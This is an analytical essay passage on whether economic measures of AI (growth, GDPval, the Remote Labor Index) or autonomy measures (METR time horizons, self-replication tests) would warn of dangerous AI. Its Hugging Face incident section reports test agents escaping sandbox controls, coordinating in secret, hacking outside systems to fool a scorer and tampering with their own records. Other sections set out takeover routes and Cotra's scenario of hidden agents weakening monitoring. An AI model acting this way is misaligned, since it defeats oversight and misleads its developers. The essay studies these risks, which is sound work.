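Taken strictly, the ability condition is false, at least for definitions that include manual work, because an AI doesn't need to be able to wash dishes to sabotage a power grid. People who rely on the alarm can fall back on a weaker claim about timing, that developers will in practice give AI the abilities for most jobs before they give it any set of abilities that is enough for a catastrophe. This claim is still demanding because it has to hold for every route to catastrophe. If a military takeover takes a thousand skills and a biological attack takes twenty, the alarm has to go off before AI has those twenty.

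The adoption condition matters less to someone who tests AI directly. An examiner who gave it a vocational exam for every occupation, as MIRI suggested, would detect economic AGI even if no firm had bought it. But most governments and voters will probably judge AI by its effect on jobs and prices, so adoption matters a great deal to them.

### Two delays

Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argued against using economic growth as a warning sign in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). He argues that the important moment is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. It might come when a company releases a dangerous AI, when the company finishes training one, or years earlier. He expects people to lose influence gradually rather than all at once.

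World output speeds up some time after AI gains the abilities that speed it up. The point of no return comes some time after AI gains the abilities that cause it. So there are two sets of abilities and two delays. Kokotajlo thinks that anyone who expects the two events to coincide has to show both that the abilities are closely related and that the delays are similar. Some invented dates show how easily the order can change:

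| | Growth speeds up | Point of no return | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick adoption | AI is able in 2030, firms need 2 years: 2032 | AI is able in 2035, then 1 year: 2036 | 4 years |
| Slow adoption | AI is able in 2030, firms need 7 years: 2037 | AI is able in 2035, then 1 year: 2036 | None, growth comes 1 year too late |
| Dangerous abilities first | AI is able in 2035, firms need 2 years: 2037 | AI is able in 2032, then 1 year: 2033 | None, growth comes 4 years too late |

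If adoption is slow, a warning based on AI's economic impact can come too late even when AI is able to do most human work five years before it can do anything catastrophic. If the dangerous abilities come first, the warning would come too late even with instant adoption.

Kokotajlo doesn't claim to know which of these the future will resemble. He describes the essay as a strong opinion, lightly held, and accepts that the point of no return could come years after growth accelerates. By acceleration he means world growth of about 9% a year or more, compared with around 3% now. Reviewing the essay later, he went further, saying most of the risk comes from scenarios in which the point of no return comes first.

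### Routes that bypass the economy

He lists nine ways this could happen, the last of which is "unknown unknowns". Several challenge the ability condition. The skills that win political or military power may be easier to develop than those that speed up a whole economy. People have often been wrong about which abilities AI would acquire first, so the order of these two is hard to predict.

An AI could also be dangerous while costing too much to replace workers. If a brilliant AI adviser cost a million dollars a day to run, or nearly $42,000 an hour, no firm would use it for ordinary work, and a definition that requires AI to be cheaper than people would not count it as a substitute for anyone. But a political faction that hopes to control a national budget might still be glad to pay $365 million a year for it.

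An AI might also need to do much less than take over. If its developers' safety method has failed without their noticing, it only has to convince the authorities that the method worked and that the critics are too anxious. Kokotajlo expects many respected people to be saying this already, so the AI could simply support them. Once the authorities were convinced, the AI's position would improve with time.

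Some of the dangers don't require an AI with its own goals. A company or government that dismisses the risk from AI could use ordinary AI tools to win the argument about it. Persuasion tools could damage public debate so badly that people can no longer agree on safety measures. A small group could cause a catastrophe with weapons that AI helped it make. In 2020 Kokotajlo thought dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, while none could noticeably accelerate world growth. An autonomy-based definition of AGI would not cover these dangers either, because people supply the goals.

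The adoption condition could also fail in other ways. Rival superpowers might keep their best AI secret, so that it does little for the civilian economy. Rules and licences might keep AI out of most industries until it is powerful enough to get round them, a possibility that Kokotajlo credits to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Factories also take time to build, and a takeover might happen faster. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years, less time than many companies need to bring a new product to market, though Kokotajlo admits that wars often take longer.

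Kokotajlo calls the list a brainstorm, and he doesn't estimate how likely each route is. A critic could object that there are far more ways for AI to be useful than to cause a catastrophe, so some economic effect should come first. Kokotajlo replies that a noticeable economic acceleration requires AI to automate an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30%. He thinks that by then AI could easily have automated enough tasks to make at least one point of no return possible.

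Whether this works depends on which tasks AI automates first. If the first 30% are answering customers' questions and filling in forms, AI may be no closer to taking over a government. And people would notice AI long before it could do 30% of tasks, even if growth stayed at 3%. So the reply better supports the claim that growth comes late than the claim that there would be no economic warning. Kokotajlo partly accepts this. When an imagined critic suggests watching the value of AI companies, he agrees that it would be a much better indicator than world output, since investors pay for profits they expect years from now.

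### When AI does AI research

Kokotajlo calls another of his routes a "sonic boom", presumably because a supersonic aircraft has already passed by the time anyone hears it. In this scenario, AI speeds up research and development, including research on AI, so much that each system is out of date before the economy has absorbed it. Suppose a new generation of AI appears every six months and firms need three years to reorganise around one. By the time the first generation shows up in the growth figures, the seventh would already exist, so people would be judging the danger from evidence about a system six generations old.

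An AI system could automate AI R&D without being able to do most human work and without being widely adopted. It can write code and run experiments without being able to drive a lorry or comfort a patient. The company that builds it can use it the same day, without having to persuade customers, regulators or trade unions. In a country with 100 million workers and 10,000 AI researchers, automating every researcher's job would directly affect only one worker in 10,000.

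Faster research isn't a catastrophe in itself, and Drexler argues that a collection of bounded services could carry it out. It also leaves some economic traces, because a company that expanded its research quickly would probably have to spend a great deal, in public view, on chips, buildings and electricity. The danger is that faster research would shorten the time between useful AI and dangerous AI, while firms took as long as before to adopt AI.

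### Christiano's doubling test

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (getting AI to do what people intend), expects large economic effects to come before the point of no return. AI Impacts records a test he suggested for this. A takeoff (AI's rise from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one) is "slow" if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling.

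Christiano's "slow takeoff" is fast by ordinary standards. It includes a four-year period in which the world economy doubles, requiring growth of about 19% a year. At 3% growth, doubling takes about 23 years. AI also changes the world sooner in a slow takeoff than in a fast one, because weaker systems already have enormous effects.

His main reason is that a worse version of a technology is usually easier to build, so it arrives first. If a somewhat worse version of AGI would have almost as large an effect as AGI itself, it will transform the world before the most dangerous systems exist. He considers nuclear weapons the biggest exception to this pattern.

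Christiano thinks the best argument against his position is that chimpanzees have brains fairly similar to ours but no industry, so an almost-human AI might also be nearly useless. He answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or manufacturing, whereas developers do select AI for usefulness, so even their unfinished systems should be useful.

He also told Kokotajlo that AI products will take much less time to develop than earlier products did. If he is right, companies could deploy each system and speed up the economy in the months or years before a much better one appears, so the sonic boom wouldn't happen. Kokotajlo reports that neither changed the other's mind.

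But even steady progress may be hard to see in total output. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into what AI produces and what everything else produces. While AI's part is small, it can grow very fast without changing the total much. A reply to that post, apparently from Christiano, considers a case where AI output simply adds to human output and triples every year. The figures below set human output at 100 and ignore its normal growth.

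| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | |
| 1 | 100 | 4 | 104 | 2% |
| 2 | 100 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 3 | 100 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 100 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

The first one-year doubling of output runs from year 4 to year 5. Over the previous four years, output almost doubles, from 101 to 200, and a little ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling. This takeoff therefore barely counts as slow by Christiano's test. If AI output grew tenfold each year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI was producing only an eighth as much as people, with no four-year doubling before it.

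A slow takeoff of this kind doesn't come with much warning either. Growth first passes Kokotajlo's 9% in year 3, and by the end of year 4 AI produces as much as all of humanity, so a government that needed two years to pass a law would be too late.

The model probably underestimates how much warning there would be, because people and AI now achieve more together than separately. If that continues, output will start to rise while AI still has serious gaps. The reply gives perhaps a 30% chance that one such gap, AI's weakness at long tasks, would by itself make the takeoff clearly slow. Someone else in the discussion thinks the gain from working together is small enough to ignore, because people would hold back the faster AI, as Amdahl's law predicts.

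The same reply raises the chance of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40 and 50%, though nearly all of the increase comes from worlds close to the boundary. It adds that the answer may depend on how we value AI research compared with other mental work. It also suggests tracking AI revenue before AI transforms the economy. Tens of trillions of dollars would make a slow takeoff very likely. If revenue reached only tens or hundreds of billions, much would depend on how to count speculative investment in AI.

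Christiano's test also differs slightly from Kokotajlo's concern, because it compares two periods of growth, while he worries that AI could become dangerous before growth speeds up. Kokotajlo imagines a government that builds a human-level AGI costing $10,000 per hour of thought. The AGI is clever enough to silence the people who would have restrained it, so the point of no return passes. But it is far too expensive to transform the economy, which takes years to speed up and doubles in four years before it doubles in one. The doubling test would classify this as a slow takeoff, even though the point of no return passed before growth sped up.

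### Conquest before growth

Kokotajlo also offers a historical precedent. By 1700, European states ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, and other societies could do little to reverse this. World output still seemed to follow its ancient trend. The Industrial Revolution is conventionally dated from 1760, and growth picked up strongly only around 1850. So a technological advantage had decided who would hold power well before it made the world much richer.

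A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, who also appears to be Christiano, disputes the figures. He points out that the UK's population had been growing at about 0.14% a year, which is enough to double a population in 500 years. If the world had kept up that rate from 5000 BC to AD 1000, its population would have grown about 4,000-fold, while common estimates are nearer 50-fold. So by the standards of the time, Britain was already growing unusually fast before 1700.

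Kokotajlo accepted that growth in the leading countries is a better measure than world growth, and that the precedent supports his argument less than he had thought. He still considered it plausible that power could shift without a matching change in growth. Another weakness of the analogy is that the conquerors already had states, ships and supplies, whereas an AI would have to acquire the equivalent.

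### Does slow adoption make AI safer?

A definition can avoid depending on adoption by assuming that adoption happens. In the definition Kokotajlo quotes, Cotra calls AI "transformative" if it would make the world economy grow ten times as fast (about 30% a year today), assuming people used it wherever that was profitable. A system can therefore qualify even if regulators ban it or its owners keep it secret. Kokotajlo criticises this definition but prefers it to ones that require the economy to actually double in a year.

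With this solution, nobody can tell from the growth figures whether the milestone has been reached. Suppose an AI could raise growth to 30%, but hospitals, schools and factories have hardly begun to use it. Under this definition, transformative AI already exists, even though growth is still 3%. To find that out, someone would have to test the system and then estimate what it could do in millions of workplaces that have never tried it. The definition also leaves the problem with the ability condition unsolved. The adviser that costs a million dollars a day is profitable almost nowhere, so it wouldn't count as transformative however much power it gave its owner.

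Slow adoption is also the historical norm. In a comment on Kokotajlo's essay, Matthew Barnett quotes the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who write that technologies such as the steam engine and the computer require costly reorganisation and may at first reduce output, productivity and employment. If AI follows the same pattern, growth figures could fall slightly just as AI becomes dangerous.

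The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology", find slow adoption reassuring. They distinguish what a system can do from the power it has. People hand over power gradually, and usually only after a system has proved reliable at less important work. Hospitals, banks and power companies are especially cautious because their mistakes can have serious consequences. If AI can do harm only through the power people give it, then the delays that keep its abilities from showing up in growth figures also limit the harm it can do, however capable it is.

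On Kokotajlo's view, slow adoption delays the warning that AI is dangerous, while on Narayanan and Kapoor's it reduces the danger itself. Which effect matters more depends on whether AI gets power only when many cautious institutions grant it. Most of the routes to power that Kokotajlo describes need only one incautious institution, such as a faction that wants an adviser or a company that automates its own research. His routes also include AI taking access that nobody gave it. Until the summer of 2026, evidence on whether current systems would try to do that came mostly from laboratory experiments.

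### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well agents built on several of its models could exploit security flaws, and had reduced the models' usual safeguards for the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of those at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

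OpenAI invited METR to investigate what the agents had done and why, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the main findings. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Around 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined it.

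The agents were trying to pass the test. A flaw in the benchmark had given many of them impossible tasks. They soon found a way to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks, but they expected an automated scorer to disqualify any answer reached improperly. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the hundreds of agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems did so mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, not to steal answers. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never switched on that check.

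The agents recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks and joined anyway. This makes the case a good example of goal-directedness in which people set the original objective and the agents chose the means, as in the second of Carro and Lagnado's stories. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* describes an agent that pursued its objective far beyond what the researchers intended. OpenAI says that the actions were misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. These descriptions are compatible because the agents kept pursuing the score while disregarding its purpose.

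However, some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own task in order to get information for the others, and agents often wanted to help their "peers" when they had nothing to gain. A system that cared only about its own score would not do this. But the agents that recruited volunteers looked for those with little of their working budget left, and told at least one of them that it had no score to lose, so the sacrifices may often have been small. The investigators didn't examine how training had produced the behaviour, so it is hard to say whether the agents had acquired a goal of helping one another or had interpreted the goal they were given more broadly.

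None of these systems had replaced most human labour, and the investigation shows how uneven their abilities were. Three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 very long transcripts, far more than they could read. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes how they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking, and found AI agents unreliable at this kind of work. Reading records and reporting accurately what they contain is an ordinary office task. The comparison is loose, because Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. Most of it came from an internal OpenAI model that the investigators couldn't question. Still, the comparison suggests that AI can become good at breaking into computers without becoming reliable at routine office work.

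The agents most resemble the imagined intruder. Economic definitions of AGI exclude them, and so do autonomy-based definitions that also require breadth, such as Aguirre's. Someone watching only for AGI under either definition would have had no reason to expect the incident. Measuring autonomy directly, by checking how long a system persists and what it does when it has no further instructions, would have been more useful than asking whether it was AGI.

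The case shows the ability condition failing for a serious crime, but it does not show that AI can already cause a catastrophe or the loss of human control. The agents didn't find a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR examined. They depended on an evaluation that OpenAI had started, and when many of their runs ended on July 12, activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. Hugging Face had cut them off by July 13. They tampered with some records of their own actions, but Greenblatt says they only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

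OpenAI and METR also agreed that the investigation would not cover the questions that matter most for judging how dangerous the agents were: the full extent of the security breach, how effective the safeguards were, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI reported that agents compromised more of its own systems after July 13, outside the period studied. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, but the investigators say nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it.

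Anthropic and Meta later said that their own AI systems had also gone rogue, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot for us and the world". Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that people should judge a takeoff partly by whether smaller failures come before catastrophic ones, because the smaller failures give everyone a chance to learn. By that measure the incident was a useful warning, and it came from a test of security skills rather than from data on wages or growth.

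Cotra, who worked on the investigation, is much more pessimistic in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She writes that, compared with the cheating AI systems were known for six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that within another six months, leading systems will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. The hidden agents could then recruit newer and more capable models and weaken the monitoring that might expose them. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the agents could come to control how it built future systems. Governments and armies might depend on those systems by then, which would put hard power within the agents' reach.

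Readers questioned this. One listed ways that AI might seize power, from a robot coup to nuclear threats, and thought most would still be unavailable in six months. Another answered that Cotra's six months referred to the hidden foothold, not to the takeover. A third wondered whether talk of rogue agents was needed, since hiding information may help a system that is trying very hard to complete its task.

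Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies to the last step of Cotra's sequence but not to the early ones. The early steps take place inside one company, so slow adoption elsewhere would not prevent them. The last step requires people to hand over power, because armies and ministries have to rely on AI before anyone can use it to control them. But a few dozen institutions could come to rely on AI in this way before most employers adopt it.

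## How do current systems score on economic and on autonomy measures?

By early 2026, experts comparing work on well-specified office tasks preferred the best AI model's work to a human professional's more often than not. On complete freelance projects, the best model now produces acceptable work about 40% of the time, up from 2.5% a year earlier. Models can also finish software tasks that would take a skilled person more than a working day. In nearly all of these tests, a person defines the task and decides what counts as success, so the results are better evidence about whether AI can deliver an order and stop, as the imagined bureau does, than about whether it could run a company for years.

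### Office tasks

OpenAI's main economic benchmark, GDPval, tests "economically valuable tasks", a phrase close to the one in OpenAI's Charter. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations that together earn about $3 trillion a year. They come from the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US GDP, and have the largest total wages in their sector among occupations done mostly on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, each of which takes an expert about seven hours to complete. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a client from a price spreadsheet.

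For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabeled work from the AI and a professional. Each comparison took over an hour. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

In the first results, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, whose work was as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties. Because ties count toward the score, a system exactly as good as the professionals would score 57% at that tie rate, with 43% wins and 14% ties. GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% is therefore well above parity on these tasks.

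But the experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so some wins reflect the experts' taste. The tasks also leave out manual work, conversations with other people and anything that relies on extensive unwritten know-how. The prompt contains all the context, whereas in an office it often takes effort to find out what the task is. Models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less context.

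The company Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, in which an AI judge compares models with one another. This version covers newer models but includes no human work, so it ranks models without measuring how close they are to a professional. The newsletter *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored over 100 points above Claude Fable 5. A lead of that size means winning roughly 64% of direct comparisons on the usual scale for such ratings.

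### Freelance projects

The *Remote Labor Index* (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a harder benchmark. Its 240 projects are mostly past work bought from freelancers on Upwork, with a few from elsewhere. Each project comes with the client's brief, any input files and the professional's finished work. The professionals took a mean of 29 hours and a median of 11.5 hours per project, and the median price was $200.

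An AI agent gets the brief and the files, and human evaluators compare what it delivers with the professional's version. It passes if its work is at least as good and a "reasonable client" would accept it. The share of projects that pass is called the automation rate. It has risen quickly:

| Date | Best system | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
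| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figure comes from a Dutch news report on the November 10 ranking, Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra third with 20.8%, so the current record depends heavily on one model. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that developed the index with the data company Scale AI, says the score is doubling every three months. That matches the past year, but the trend can't continue for long, because one more doubling would take the score from 41% to 82% and a second would exceed 100%.

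Some of the rise is due to better testing. Brand and Burnham report that agents originally had one hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. By July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it approved it or the money ran out. Test conditions can greatly affect scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on the game-based benchmark ARC-AGI-3, depending on the software around it (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*).

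The automation rate ignores cost, though the budget for Fable 5 in the July tests was up to $150 per project, not far below the median price of $200. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also calculate "autoflation", the percentage by which AI reduces the cost of the whole set of projects:

autoflation = 1 − Σ min(cost(H), cost(AI)) / Σ cost(H)

Here cost(H) is what the professional charged, and cost(AI) is what the cheapest AI that completed the project cost, or infinity if none did. Suppose three projects cost $100, $200 and $700, and AI can complete only the first, for $10. The automation rate is 33%, but the total cost falls only from $1,000 to $910, so autoflation is 9%.

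The index also does not represent all remote work. It covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and excludes projects that involve talking to the client or waiting months to see whether the work succeeded. Outsiders can examine only ten of the projects, and the research institute Epoch AI gives the benchmark the verdict "Not enough info" in its review, *Remote Labor Index*.

### Why the scores were so far apart

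OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 71% of GDPval comparisons but completed only 2.5% of the RLI projects. Brand and Burnham suggest this is because RLI projects take people longer and mostly require images, video, sound or 3D models, which AI handles less well than text.

The second reason now looks much stronger than the first. When the Center for AI Safety grouped projects by how long they had taken a professional, the newer models did as well on the long projects as on the short ones, and perhaps slightly better. Models still could not do some work that is quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music, but they finished some digital art and coding in minutes that would have taken a person hours.

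The early successes and failures fit this explanation. Successes were concentrated in sound effects, logos, data retrieval and report writing, the last of which is close to what GDPval mostly tests. Among the failures that Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* analyses, 45.6% involved amateurish work and 35.7% involved incomplete work, such as a video that stopped early. In 14.8%, the parts didn't match, so that a house might change its design from one view to the next. (A project could fail in several ways.)

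GPT-5.5 failed in a more troubling way when a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. It built a crude 3D model, then used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that wasn't based on the 3D model. An evaluator who looked only at the picture might have accepted it. When the Center for AI Safety used an AI judge instead of human evaluators, GPT-5.5's automation rate came out at 17.9% rather than 6.25%, though the judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order. Results that rely on AI judges, including Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval, may therefore show which model is ahead more reliably than how much work any model can do.

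A very high score on both benchmarks would not mean that AI could take over whole jobs. Brand and Burnham expect AI that scored this high to change how people do those jobs, with less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking. Epoch AI tested six models on 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026) say in *The Epoch Brief* that AI cannot yet automate Epoch.

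### What firms are doing

In July 2026, 22% of businesses in the US Census Bureau's survey were using AI. This is only weak evidence of how much human work AI has replaced, because a firm where employees use a chatbot to draft emails counts the same as one that has replaced its accounts department with AI.

The RLI results should show up first in freelance work, since clients can switch to AI without dismissing anyone. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published in November 2026, found that demand was shifting between types of freelance work and that projects related to AI had larger budgets and involved more hours. This is compatible with AI taking over some small jobs while creating larger ones, but a simple count of automated projects wouldn't lead us to expect it. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the answer, and budgets for AI-related projects don't show what happened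 to freelancers who used to do other projects.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how much an AI system can do without help. METR gives people with relevant skills a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. According to a review of the method on the programming blog emptysqua.re, a task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. The mean leaves out people who gave up or failed, so a task that defeats many experts may look shorter than it should.

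AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

In this formula, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the system's time horizon, and β is how sharply the system's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. If a system has a four-hour horizon and β is 1, it would succeed at 88% of one-hour tasks, 27% of eight-hour tasks and 12% of sixteen-hour tasks. It would succeed 80% of the time at tasks of about an hour and a half. A four-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that people could safely leave the system alone with four hours of work.

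The horizon refers to how long a task would take a person, not how long the system runs. An agent may take ten minutes to do something that would take a person all day.

METR's time-horizon estimates rose from about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR gave only a lower bound of 16 hours. It considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using, because too few of them are long enough to show where a system starts to fail.

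The choice of tasks affects shorter horizons too. When METR (2026) updated its task suite in January, its horizon estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR's best estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range of 75 minutes to nearly six hours.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure also depends on how evaluators score cheating. Suppose a system attempts ten long tasks, completes four honestly, passes three by exploiting a flaw in the test, and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% if evaluators discard the three cheated attempts. Since the horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50%, the scoring rule determines whether tasks of this length fall within it.

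An economic measure should count these attempts as failures, because a client who paid for a working program didn't get one. For someone worried about control, the same attempts are evidence of ability, because the system found an obstacle, looked for a way round it and reached its target by means its developers hadn't intended. OpenAI's agents did the same when they broke into Hugging Face. A lower time horizon can therefore hide the persistence that an autonomy-based definition is meant to capture.

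In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, models did worse when the work required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, but its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of programs that either work or don't, but nobody can judge a research direction that quickly.

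### Autonomy in units of human labour

A time horizon is partly an economic measure and partly an autonomy measure. To finish a twelve-hour task alone, a system has to plan, notice its own mistakes and change course, which takes some goal-directedness. But the unit is an hour of skilled human work, much as in Restrepo's model. A firm might use a twelve-hour horizon to estimate how much work it can delegate at once. METR has used the same measure to judge whether a model could automate AI research or carry out "rogue replication" (copying itself and operating outside anyone's control).

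Time horizons are less useful for either purpose if the time a task takes humans is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. The Center for AI Safety decided against calculating them from its freelance projects because AI success didn't fall as projects got longer. It accepts that longer tasks are harder for AI in specific fields such as coding. METR's figures may therefore be sound for software but a very poor guide to AI's performance in architecture.

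Time horizons also leave out most of what distinguishes the founder from the bureau, because a person chooses each task and the test ends when the task is done.

Self-replication tests come closer to measuring independence. RepliBench, published by the UK AI Security Institute in 2025, divides self-replication into obtaining resources, copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) out of a secured system, getting the copy running on new computers, and keeping it running. The best model at that time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. On the hardest versions of the tasks, the number of groups fell to 9. Models could rent computers and write programs that spread, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

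The institute concluded that those models weren't a credible threat. That result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, because it is old and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of only about an hour. It still shows how a system can have most of the necessary skills without being able to combine them.

People also decide how much autonomy to allow. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, Anthropic studied how people used its programming agent, Claude Code. New users let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often. They seem to have moved from approving everything in advance to watching and stepping in, rather than simply supervising less. Programmers can usually undo an agent's mistakes, so people in jobs where that is harder might be slower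 to make this change.

### AI doing AI research

AI research is paid work, so automating it counts towards meeting an economic definition of AGI. It is also the work whose automation could most quickly give AI more autonomy. Most of the evidence on its automation comes from AI companies themselves.

Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude had contributed, so the rating is not independent.

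In September, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the work and set the priorities. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully needed human intervention. The system is impressive for the labour it saves, but much less so for its autonomy. If a person spends 20 minutes helping an agent finish a task that would have taken eight hours, the company saves over 95% of the time, but the agent would have failed on its own.

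METR provided a more independent check when it spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic. Its main estimate, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's best guess that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI. Most of this comes from people using AI as a research assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

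Staff with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. One explanation for why progress is only twice as fast is that people overestimate how much AI helps them, which is likely in an informal poll. Another is Amdahl's law. If half of the work went 12 times as fast and the other half didn't change, the whole would go about 1.8 times as fast, close to what METR found. The unchanged half might include waiting for experiments to finish and deciding which ones to run.

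Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk. The estimate deserves more weight than Anthropic's own figures, but readers have to trust METR's judgement more than is usual for such an important claim.

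Public tests can fill part of the gap. In FrontierML, an agent gets $10, $50 or $200 to spend on data and computing, and must produce the best model it can for each of 21 tasks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 481*, reports that stronger agents reliably got better results when they had more money to spend. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, but other researchers created the benchmark. Like Suleyman's million-dollar test, FrontierML measures resource management as well as technical skill, but here too a person has already decided what is worth building.

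### The same models on both measures

Few models have comparable results on all of these tests. The table shows four models with comparable results on at least two. METR's figures for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 date from January 2026, before METR made a correction that lowered recent estimates by up to 20%.

| Model | GDPval, wins and ties | Remote Labor Index | METR 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
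| GPT-5 | below 47.6% | 1.7% | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 3.8% | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 71% | 2.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 4.2% | about 12 hours |

Opus 4.6 did much better on the autonomy measure than on the economic one. It had an even chance of completing a software task that takes a person 12 hours, and the median freelance project in the Remote Labor Index (RLI) takes 11.5 hours. If it had done as well on freelance work as on software tasks, it would have completed about half of the RLI projects, but it completed only one in 24.

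Models with longer time horizons still completed more freelance projects, although the difference between 3.8% and 4.2% is one project out of 240. Since then, the RLI record has risen tenfold, and the leading models' time horizons are probably now too long for METR's older tasks to measure.

On present evidence, economic and autonomy scores differ a great deal at any one time but rise together. Much of the gap reflects the difference between software and other kinds of work rather than the difference between doing a job and pursuing a goal. The results therefore can't settle whether the two definitions would classify a much more capable system differently. None of the benchmarks in the table tries to test this, which would require evaluators to give AI long, open-ended responsibilities and record what it does when nobody has told it what to do next.

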